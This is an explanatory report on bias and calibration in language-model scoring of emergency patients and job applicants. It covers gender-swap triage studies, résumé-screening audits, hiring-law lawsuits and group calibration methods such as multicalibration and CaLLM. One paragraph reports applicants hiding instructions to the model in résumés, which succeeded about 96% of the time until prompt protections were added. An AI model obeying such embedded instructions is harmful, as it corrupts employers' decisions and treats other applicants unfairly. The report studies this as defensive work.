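| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 2.0 points |

DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man less urgent in 3.8%. Yet women and men had nearly the same admission rates at each of its five levels. From most to least urgent, the rates were 78%, 58%, 43%, 20% and 9% for women and 78%, 57%, 43%, 20% and 8% for men.

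### How both results can hold

Doctors may admit women less often than men with the same description. Suppose 100 men and 100 women arrive with identical descriptions, and doctors admit 55 of the men and 45 of the women. Among all other patients of either gender, doctors admit 55% of those at level 2 and 45% of those at level 3. A model that puts these 100 men at level 2 and these 100 women at level 3 fails the swap test, but within each level, men and women have the same admission rate. If the model put all 200 at level 2, it would pass the swap test, but women at that level would have a lower admission rate than men.

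Some real scores pass a swap test but fail group calibration in this way. Tools that predict reoffending without using gender give the same score when a person's gender is swapped, but according to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), they tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's.

The changes could also largely cancel out. Suppose gender makes no difference to admission. Of 1,000 descriptions, 440 clearly belong at level 2 and have a 60% admission rate, 440 clearly belong at level 3 and have a 40% rate, and 120 are borderline and have a 50% rate. The model's ratings change with gender only in the borderline cases. It puts the man at level 2 and the woman at level 3 in 82 of them, and does the reverse in the other 38. These counts roughly match DeepSeek's results.

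| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 2 | 522 | 478 |
| Admitted from level 2 | 305 (58.4%) | 283 (59.2%) |
| Patients at level 3 | 478 | 522 |
| Admitted from level 3 | 195 (40.8%) | 217 (41.6%) |

The admission gap is only 0.8 points at each level, although the model favors men by more than 2 to 1. Even if all 120 changes went against women, the gap would be 2.1 points. Young and Matthews had decided in advance that a gap below 3 points was acceptable, so their check could miss a completely one-sided bias of this size.

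### Which explanation fits the data

There is some evidence that this hospital admitted women less often. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33.5% of women's emergency visits and 37.8% of men's led to admission. Among men and women with similar complaints, triage levels, vital signs and other illnesses, men's odds of admission were still 1.16 times women's. At that ratio, if doctors admit 50% of women, they admit about 54% of comparable men. The listed adjustments do not include age, which may explain part of the difference.

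However, the calibration check in *EQUITRIAGE* probably could not detect such a difference. Young and Matthews linked each description to the hospital visit it came from, then calculated admission rates for the female and male descriptions, apparently including the swapped versions. If so, a man whom the hospital admitted also counts as an admitted woman, and the "women" and "men" in the comparison are the same patients with the same outcomes.

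The paper doesn't say so, but the close match between the rates suggests that they include the swapped versions. Gemini put only 1.6% of descriptions at level 1. Without the swapped versions, that would be about 150 patients, or roughly 75 of each gender. Chance alone would typically put their admission rates about 5 points apart, but the reported rates are both 84%.

So the data are consistent with the changes having little net effect, but the method may have ruled out the alternative from the start. If so, the small gap shows only that swapping gender barely changes the mix of patients at each level. Researchers would need to compare the original descriptions alone to find out whether a level means the same thing for real women and real men. If doctors admit comparable men about 4 points more often, DeepSeek's lower ratings for women would probably offset only a small part of that difference.

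Young and Matthews compare their result to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates in the COMPAS debate, but they note that the theorem behind that conflict does not cover swap tests. A model can pass both of their checks if gender makes no difference to the outcome once the rest of the description is known.

### Removing demographic details

Young and Matthews then deleted each patient's name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral. In a separate test, they kept these details but asked the models to reason step by step. The table also shows how well each model's levels agreed with the levels nurses had assigned. On this measure, 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

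| Model | Pairs changed: standard | Details removed | Step by step | Agreement: standard | Details removed | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 57.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 46.9% | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 46.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
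| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

Without the demographic details, the two versions of a patient are the same text, so any difference between their ratings must be run-to-run variation. This variation occurred even though the models ran at temperature 0. DeepSeek rated identical texts differently almost as often as it changed its rating after a gender swap, but the swap made the changes go against women more often.

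This weakens the study's main result, that changing gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of ratings. Mistral's and Nemotron's ratings changed even more often between identical texts, so their rates are not evidence that gender affected them. The evidence for a gender effect is much stronger for Gemini and somewhat stronger for GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews treated any rate above 5% as more than random variation, but they measured that variation directly only for Gemini, whose rating changed in 2 of 499 repeated cases. The comparison with identical texts is also imperfect, because a description without an age may be harder to rate consistently.

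Removing the details brought DeepSeek's ratio down from 2.15 to 1.00, but when the texts are identical, only chance can make the ratings favor either gender. When Young and Matthews removed name and gender but kept age, the ratio was 1.25, and they concluded that age accounts for part of the bias. The evidence for this is weak because the test compared the new ratings with the original ones, not the ratings of two identical texts. Their tests of single details are more informative. Changing only the gender words gave DeepSeek a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same gender and race, gave 1.02.

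Agreement with the nurses fell for all five models when the details were missing. Age is medically relevant, so its absence may explain part of the fall. Young and Matthews also tried leaving the details in and telling the models to ignore them. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, at 2.12. The share of changed pairs rose to 34.3% for Mistral and 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

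Step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the nurses for every model and made ratings change more often for four of the five. Gemini was the exception only because it put 93% of patients at level 1, which left little room for change. Young and Matthews suggest that listing risk factors one by one led the models to treat each as a reason for more urgency.

DeepSeek's results became worse for women overall, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Far more ratings changed, and it now rated the woman less urgent in 33.0% of pairs and the man in 24.5%. The difference between these shares grew from 4.4 to 8.6 points. Some of the extra changes may be run-to-run variation, which Young and Matthews did not measure for this prompt.

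### Equal admission does not mean equal need

Even a proper calibration check against admission would depend on doctors' decisions, which may also be biased. If doctors admit fewer women than men with the same need, a model can be calibrated for admission and still understate women's need, much as the hospital cost score understated Black patients' illness.

Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, looked for such a bias in the same hospital's records. They estimated how high a patient's risk of death had to be before doctors admitted the patient. The threshold for admission was 0.43% for women and 0.32% for men, and the threshold for intensive care was 5.1% for women and 4.5% for men. Nurses also gave women slightly less urgent triage levels than men at the same estimated risk. They stress that these differences are small and that their model can't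 explain them. Women may, for example, have come more often when beds were scarce.

A swap test can also help detect bias in human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) applied one to a model trained to imitate triage nurses, using more than 150,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux, France. Young and Matthews report that the model rated the same case as less urgent about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman.

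The five urgency levels are also coarse, and each can contain patients with very different chances of admission. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that calibration needs careful interpretation when scores consist of a few categories. In this example, every level has the same admission rate for both genders:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 100 with a 75% chance, 100 with a 55% chance | 200 with a 65% chance |
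| Level 3 | 200 with a 45% chance | 100 with a 55% chance, 100 with a 35% chance |
| Admission rate at level 2 | 65% | 65% |
| Admission rate at level 3 | 45% | 45% |

A man with a 55% chance of admission gets level 2, while a woman with the same chance gets level 3 and may wait longer. The calibration check doesn't detect this gap, but a swap test would if these men and women had the same descriptions apart from gender.

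Admission is also only a rough measure of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day. Young and Matthews combined all complaints in their calibration check, so it could easily miss a problem confined to one complaint. DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10. Checking chest pain patients separately, with heart attacks as the outcome, would be a better test of whether those lower ratings put women at risk.

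## Language models that score job applicants

Researchers test language models on job applications in much the same ways as on emergency patients. Some check whether a model ranks better-qualified applicants higher. Others run swap tests or compare the share of each group that passes a threshold. To check group calibration, an employer would also need records of job performance, which these studies do not have.

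### A different cut-off for each model

The same score can mean different things when it comes from different models. Roy and colleagues began their audit with 14 job descriptions from India, in fields such as software, law and medicine. For each job, they had a language model write a résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. They then made 14 other versions of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. One version of a software engineer's résumé, for example, leaves out experience with databases.

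Four models then evaluated all 210 résumés, 20 times each. One task produced a suitability score from 0 to 100, and another produced only a decision on whether to shortlist the applicant. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off score that best separated the résumés it shortlisted from those it rejected. The accuracy in the table is the average of the share of shortlisted résumés that score at or above the cut-off and the share of rejected résumés that score below it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

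| Model | Best cut-off | Accuracy of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

A résumé that scores 60 is above the cut-off for MiniMax and Nemotron but well below it for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. A score of 75 is above all four cut-offs, by 22 points for MiniMax but by only 2 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. The cut-off of 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS is approximate, because no single cut-off matches the recommendations very well for those two models.

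Roy and colleagues describe these differences as poor calibration, but they compare each model's scores only with its own recommendations. A low cut-off could come from low scores or from lenient recommendations. MiniMax's recommendations for the software engineer were lenient. It shortlisted every version every time, even though its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. To find out whether 53 or 73 is the better cut-off, an employer would have to see how applicants with scores in that range perform.

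### Picking the better-qualified applicant

An employer can also show a model several résumés together and ask which is best. The answer then depends on the order of the résumés, a problem that scoring each one separately avoids. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The researchers also tried sets of four résumés in all 24 possible orders, and the models were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last.

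*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used similar pairs of résumés, built from 186 job advertisements, and allowed the models to decline to choose. When the résumés differed by one relevant qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 90% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 47%. When they differed by three qualifications, the figures were 99% and 82%.

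Most of the failures were refusals to choose. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the stronger résumé in 72% of pairs, declined to choose in 26%, and picked the weaker one in only 2%. When it did choose, then, it was nearly always right. Counting each refusal as half a correct choice, as the AUC does with ties, gives 85%.

These pairs are easier than most hiring decisions, because one applicant has every relevant qualification that the other has and at least one more. Real applicants usually have different strengths, and the employer has to decide which matter most. The models also picked the stronger résumé 9 percentage points less often, on average, when the résumés were real ones from an internet forum.

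A ranking can also depend on how applicants write. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's skills and experience in five ways: the original bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, polished AI prose, and the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a file. Six small models scored each résumé separately. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs. But when Chen and Xiao changed the presentation of both résumés in the same way, the result changed in 29.6% of comparisons. For the other models, the figure was between 29% and 46%.

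About a fifth of these comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, so a change in their order is not a mistake. But a large effect of presentation could still make a score mean different things for different groups. Suppose polished prose raises scores without making anyone better at the job, and people in group A use AI to polish their résumés more often than those in group B. Applicants from A who score 75 would then tend to succeed less often than those from B with the same score. Chen and Xiao did not compare groups, so their results do not show whether this happens.

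Some applicants hide instructions to the model in their résumés. In Roy and colleagues' tests, these instructions succeeded about 96% of the time when the prompt had no protection against them. Adding clear rules about who may change a decision and specially marking the résumé text reduced the success rate to below 6%. Without such protection, a high score may reflect the hidden instruction more than the applicant.

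### Changing names and hobbies

Swap tests in hiring have found differences in both directions. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of every application, with names and pronouns that suggested an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white woman or man. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated the applicants from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

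The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants than to white applicants. The differences were smaller for the two Mistral models. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

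These models are now old, but Castleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in some newer ones. They made models choose between two equally qualified applicants of different race or gender. The models picked white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When the models could decline to choose and the résumés mentioned race or gender openly, for example through an award from a professional association, they wrongly favored white men in 14% of pairs and other groups in 24% on average.

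By contrast, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that models favored Chinese and white men. The study tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, another Tamil and classical Indian dance. The models could infer an applicant's ethnicity from these details with near-perfect accuracy, so removing names does not hide it.

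Roy and colleagues found no overall difference between surnames from India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other Indian surnames, but individual scores could be far apart. GPT-OSS-120B gave one version of a software résumé 55 with the name Pooja Nadar and 78 with the name Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Such cases are weak evidence of bias, because some models in the triage study rated even identical texts differently from one run to the next.

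The studies used different names and details, jobs, countries and models, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But an employer can't assume that a swap test of one model in Texas predicts what another model will do in Singapore. Gaebler and colleagues also warn against generalizing from their results, because earlier studies had found disparities in both directions.

### Qualifications that count differently by group

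A model can give two groups the same average score and still treat their qualifications differently. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* tested this with 10,800 invented profiles of freelance software developers in France. The researchers, from the freelance marketplace Malt, combined every level of experience, skill, price, reputation and other attributes with first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated each profile for 16 projects.

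Changing a European man's name to a woman's or an Arab man's changed the average score by no more than 0.002 points on the 10-point scale. But the names affected how much some qualifications counted. Too little experience lowered a score by about 2.25 points in general, but by 0.07 points less for Arab men. Having no completed projects or ratings on the platform lowered a score by about 1.2 points, and by 0.07 points more for Arab men. Women lost fewer points for inexperience but more for charging unusually low rates.

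These differences are tiny compared with the effects of the qualifications, and they partly cancel out. They could matter more in other settings. Demographic details had more influence when Gemini ranked profiles side by side instead of scoring them separately.

Whether a model gives the same information equal or different weight across groups does not prove whether its score means the same thing for each group. Suppose some clients avoid hiring newcomers with Arabic names. A score that predicts who gets hired would then have to give a missing reputation more weight for Arab men, although this would build the clients' prejudice into the score. If the score were meant to predict good work instead, the same extra weight could be an error. The study had no data on who was hired or how well they worked.

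The scores also seem far too high if taken literally. The researchers treat a score of 2.5 as a 25% chance of being hired, so the average score of 6.5 would mean a 65% chance. If a client considered ten typical profiles for one project, their chances would add up to 6.5 hires, but at most one of the ten could get the job.

### Eightfold's test of its own product

Real applications with known results are harder to obtain, but the hiring-software company Eightfold has them because employers use its platform. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written by Eightfold employees, compares the company's own model, Match Score, with nine language models on about 10,000 candidate-job pairs. The researchers removed names and contact details from the résumés and counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as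 an on-site interview, a job offer or a hire.

Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, and the best language models reached 0.77. To compare groups, the researchers counted applicants as selected if they scored at or above a model's median. They then divided each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its selection-rate ratio. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the language models. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The table shows the selection rates for Match Score and GPT-4o.

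| Group | Selected by Match Score | Selected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 66.9% | 64.4% |
| Two or more races | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Lowest rate divided by highest | 0.957 | 0.774 |

GPT-4o's low ratio comes from the gap between Native American and Asian applicants. Black applicants passed at 96% of the rate for white applicants. The margin of error is 0.07, so GPT-4o's true ratio could be above 0.8. But several other models had much lower ratios, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference from Match Score.

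The comparison favors Eightfold's product in several ways. Eightfold ran the test itself and had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, while the language models saw only the résumé and the job description. The outcome being predicted was also the employer's decision, so a high AUC shows only that a model predicts employers' choices. If employers saw Match Score's ratings before deciding, the ratings could have influenced the outcomes they seemed to predict. Anzenberg and colleagues do not say whether employers saw the ratings.

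Anzenberg and colleagues call Match Score's output "a calibrated score from 1–5", but they don't report how often candidates with each score succeeded, either overall or by group. Their data included scores, outcomes, and candidates' self-reported race and gender, so they could have checked, for example, whether Black candidates with a 4 received interviews and offers as often as Asian candidates with a 4. This would have tested what a 4 means only for employers' decisions.

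### Why equal selection rates do not show equal meaning

A selection-rate ratio uses no outcomes, so it cannot show what a score means. An employer who assigned scores at random would have a ratio close to 1. The ratio can be 1 when a score ranks people well but means different things for different groups, and it can be far below 1 when the score means the same thing for everyone. In this example, two models each score 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. Applicants get either a 75 or a 25, and the employer selects those with a 75.

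| | Model X, group A | Model X, group B | Model Y, group A | Model Y, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 75 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| Successes among them | 85 | 65 | 90 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Success rate with a 75 | 85% | 65% | 75% | 75% |

Model X has a perfect ratio of 1, but applicants it scores at 75 are much more likely to succeed if they are in A than in B. With model Y, a 75 means the same chance of success in both groups, but the ratio is 0.5. More people in A get a 75 because, in this example, more of them are likely to succeed.

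The employer could raise model Y's ratio to 1, making the selection rates equal, by giving a 75 to another 60 applicants from B who now have a 25. But if a quarter of those 60 succeed, then 60 of the 120 B applicants with a 75 will succeed, so a 75 would mean a 50% chance of success in B and a 75% chance in A.

The ratio also depends on the threshold. When Gaebler and colleagues selected only applicants whom GPT-3.5 rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When they selected everyone rated 4 or higher, white applicants passed more often. With a threshold of 3, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates are imprecise, but they show that the same ratings can seem to give different groups an advantage at different thresholds. Eightfold's test used only the median as a threshold, and Match Score and GPT-4o selected most applicants at that threshold. An employer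 who interviews one applicant in ten would need to know the ratio at a much higher threshold.

A low ratio also doesn't show whether a model treats similar people differently. Gaebler and colleagues point out that one group may be better qualified than another, which is why they added a swap test. But a test that swaps names can also miss the causes of a low ratio. The language models in Eightfold's test were given no names, yet they selected groups at widely different rates, so the differences must come from the rest of the résumé.

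The ratio is still useful because it shows who loses opportunities, and an employer can calculate it as soon as the scores arrive. It can also expose a problem that group calibration misses. If every applicant's score is their group's base rate, the scores are calibrated within each group, but a threshold between the two rates makes the ratio zero.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, relies on this ratio. Employers that use automated tools to classify or recommend applicants need an independent "bias audit". According to Gaebler and colleagues, the auditor must calculate and publish the selection-rate ratio by race and gender. The auditor does not have to check whether a score predicts job performance, or whether it does so equally well for each group. In the example, model X would look better than model Y in such an audit.

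As of 2024, the law also did not require employers to do anything about a disparity, and employers could decide whether it covered them. Gaebler and colleagues report that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. Enforcement may have become stricter since. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement ineffective, and that the city began its own investigations and issued its first real fines in 2026. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day.

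### No check against job performance

None of these seven studies compares a language model's scores with applicants' later job performance, for any group or overall. The table shows what each study tests.

| Study | Ranking | Selection rates by group | Response to a swap | Group calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Against known qualifications | No | Names | No |
| Castleman and colleagues | Against known qualifications | Only for equally qualified pairs | Names, awards and memberships | No |
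| Chen and Xiao | Against known qualifications | No | Presentation only | No |
| Gaebler and colleagues | No | Yes | Names and pronouns | No |
| Tan and colleagues | No | Only for equally qualified résumés | Languages, activities and hobbies | No |
| *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* | No | No | First names | No |
| Anzenberg and colleagues | Against employers' decisions | Yes | No | No |

Five of the studies used résumés written by language models or researchers, so they had no real applicants whose work they could review. Gaebler and colleagues had real applicants but did not use records of the applicants' teaching. Eightfold's data came closest to measuring job performance because its customers had made decisions about real applicants, but an interview invitation does not show how someone would have done the job.

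The evidence therefore supports a limited use of these scores. Several models can usually tell a clearly better-qualified applicant from a similar one with fewer qualifications. For every model in these studies, it remains unknown whether applicants who score 75 have a 75% chance of success, or whether women and men with that score have the same chance. To find out, an employer would have to run an audit like the one described for admission tests, using reviews of its own employees.

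### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Two US lawsuits challenge hiring scores on different legal grounds. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, job seekers accuse the software company Workday of screening out applicants because they are Black, female, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the case on June 22, 2026. Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The ruling does not decide whether Workday discriminated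 against anyone.

One surviving claim is that the software rejects applicants based on signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. This resembles the problem with using past medical costs in the hospital score. Suppose a gap usually predicts weaker performance, but not when illness caused it. A model that lowers the score of everyone with a gap would underrate people whose gaps were caused by illness. Among applicants who scored 75, these people would do better at work, on average, than the rest. Employers could seldom check this because they rarely know why an applicant has a gap.

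The case against Eightfold concerns applicants' right to see and correct their scores, so the plaintiffs do not need to prove that the scores are biased. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that the company collects information about applicants from online sources and scores them from 0 to 5 by their "likelihood of success". They say that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, so federal and California law requires Eightfold to tell applicants about them and let them dispute errors.

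The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the federal law on consumer reports does not cover software that analyzes applicants' information for an employer's internal use. On October 1, 2026, Mills still described the question as open.

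If applicants win the right to see their scores, they will be able to correct a wrong job title or a missing degree. But they could not tell from their own reports whether a score of 4 means the same likelihood of success for them as for applicants from another group, because comparing the two requires the scores and outcomes of many people.

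## Correcting scores for groups, and what employment law allows

An employer or software company that has scores and outcomes for many people can compare groups and also correct the scores so that a 75 means the same thing in each group. This is fairly easy with enough data, but US employment law limits the use of such corrections in hiring.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) reports one of the most thorough tests of such a correction, applying a method called CaLLM to language-model judges. Given a request and two answers, a judge outputs its confidence that a person would prefer the first answer. Judges tend to favor answers based on their position, their length, or whether they come from the judge's own model family. The paper treats each of these biases as a failure of group calibration. For example, if a judge is 80% confident in a set of longer answers that people prefer only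 65% of the time, it is 15 points overconfident for that group. CaLLM corrects the judge's confidence for many such groups at once, building on simpler methods that also work for scores assigned to people.

### One curve for everyone

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to success rates. A common version is

log odds of success = a + b × log odds of the score

If a is −1.1 and b is 1, the correction divides the odds by 3. A score of 75 means odds of 3 to 1, so the corrected odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. The method fits only two numbers, so it needs little data, but it works poorly if the true curve has a different shape.

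Isotonic regression requires only that corrected scores never fall as the original scores rise. Suppose equal numbers of people score 60, 70 and 80, and their success rates are 50%, 45% and 70%. The people with a 70 did worse than those with a 60, so the method gives both groups a corrected score of 47.5, and people with an 80 get a corrected score of 70. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, but it fits chance differences in the data more closely and creates ties.

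Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, point out that both methods use the score alone, so they treat everyone with the same score alike. In this example, groups A and B are equally common at every score:

| Original score | Success rate in A | Success rate in B | Corrected score, one curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 15% | 25 |
| 75 | 60% | 40% | 50 |
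| 90 | 85% | 65% | 75 |

The corrected scores are right for all applicants together, but they are still 10 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B.

### A separate curve for each group

The obvious remedy is to fit one curve to A's outcomes and another to B's:

| Original score | Corrected score in A | Corrected score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 75 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 85 | 65 |

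The scores are now calibrated in both groups. But two applicants who both had a 75 now have a 60 and a 40, so with a threshold of 50, only the applicant from group A passes.

This method also needs enough outcomes from every group, which is difficult when people belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, and most employers would have few or no employees in most of them.

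### Multicalibration

Multicalibration checks the groups themselves instead of every combination, so ten yes-or-no characteristics make only 20 groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe the basic procedure:

1. For each group and score, find the gap between the score and the actual success rate.
2. Choose the group and score with the highest value of (share of all people) × gap².
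3. Replace the score of those people with their success rate.
4. Repeat until the remaining errors are small enough.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the value calculated in step 2. In the next example, a model gives 400 applicants a score of 60. Each row of the table has 100 applicants, and the employer checks four groups: A, B, people who changed careers and people who did not.

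| | Success rate | Original score | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, same career | 70% | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| A, changed careers | 50% | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| B, same career | 60% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B, changed careers | 40% | 60 | 45 | 45 |

At first, a score of 60 looks right for group A because 60% of its members succeed, but two errors of 10 points cancel out. The largest error is for career changers, of whom only 45% succeed, so the first correction lowers their scores to 45. The largest remaining error is for the A members who still have a 60, of whom 70% succeed, so the second correction raises their scores to 70.

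Now no group is off by more than 5 points at any score. An employer who can accept that much error can stop here. Two more corrections, for career changers in A and then in B, would remove the rest.

### What CaLLM achieved

CaLLM finds groups of comparisons where the judge's confidence is too high or too low, without anyone having to list the groups. It converts both answers to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and subtracts one from the other. A program called MCGrad then uses the difference and the judge's confidence to search for the groups.

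The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of human preferences or verified answers, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the main judge. They fitted the correction on four-fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. To measure error, they sorted the comparisons in each group by the judge's confidence and found the range where the errors added up to the most. The table shows the results for groups defined by answer length, and lower numbers are better.

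| Test set | Comparisons | Raw judge | Best rival method | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety-related requests) | 73,900 | 22.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl (chatbot users' votes) | 53,800 | 16.2 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE (users' votes in many languages) | 10,200 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench (verified answers) | 3,000 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
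| MT-Bench (human ratings) | 709 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The rival methods include asking the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaging the results; mixing parts of the two answers together in the prompt; and estimating what the judge would say if both answers were equally long. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of test set and bias (PKU has no information on model family). A method that targets one bias can leave the others in place. On RewardBench, averaging both orders gave the lowest error for position, at 6.1 compared with CaLLM's 6.9. But across position, length, family and their combinations, averaging had an error of 11.7, compared with CaLLM's 7.3.

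The improvement was smallest on MT-Bench, which has the fewest comparisons. Part of the remaining error there is probably due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated judge would show a larger error in a small sample. Still, most employers also have small samples, with outcomes for hundreds of employees rather than tens of thousands.

CaLLM also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. The judge's choice changes only when a correction moves its confidence across 50%. If the new confidence in those cases is 60% and well calibrated, the new choice is right 60% of the time and the old one 40%. Changing a tenth of all choices would then add 2 percentage points of accuracy.

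Platt scaling is a fairer comparison for CaLLM than most rival methods because it learns from the same human preferences. It raised accuracy by only about 1 point, but achieved about two-thirds of CaLLM's reduction in log loss. So fitting one curve for everyone corrects much of the judge's general overconfidence, but it corrects much less of the difference between groups. CaLLM had a lower group error than Platt scaling in all 14 combinations.

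All these tests involve choices between two answers, so they don't show how well the method would work for rating single CVs. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* leaves ratings of single items to future work.

### Why naming a group still helps

The embeddings already contain a lot of information about the groups. A model could use them to identify the length group with a median accuracy of about 92% and the family group with 98%. Yet telling CaLLM which group each comparison belonged to lowered the error in all 14 combinations, with an average reduction of 32% for length.

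The proof behind CaLLM explains part of this. The error left in a group depends on how much information the embeddings lack about the judge's errors, multiplied by how much they lack about who belongs to the group. If either amount is small, little of this error remains. Naming the group makes the second amount zero. The product also explains why CaLLM reduced the error for position on PKU from 12.3 to 2.8, even though the embeddings did not reveal the position group at all.

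Naming groups did not always reduce the error. When the researchers used a small separate model for the embeddings, the error for model family rose slightly on RewardBench and MT-Bench. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the judge, the error for position rose from 11.8 to 12.0 on MT-Bench. These increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Finding groups that nobody named

A correction can also miss groups that nobody thought of. Fedorova and colleagues estimated how likely a Qwen model's answers were to be correct, and corrected the estimates by topic. For computer-security answers with an estimate of 70% to 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other answers.

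Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or checked a step. This lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with correcting by topic alone. Using only the reasoning groups also improved calibration by topic. These groups seem to have captured causes of error that are more common in some topics than in others. Similarly, if an employer's score is wrong for career changers, and one ethnic group has more of them, correcting for career changes would reduce the difference in calibration between ethnic groups.

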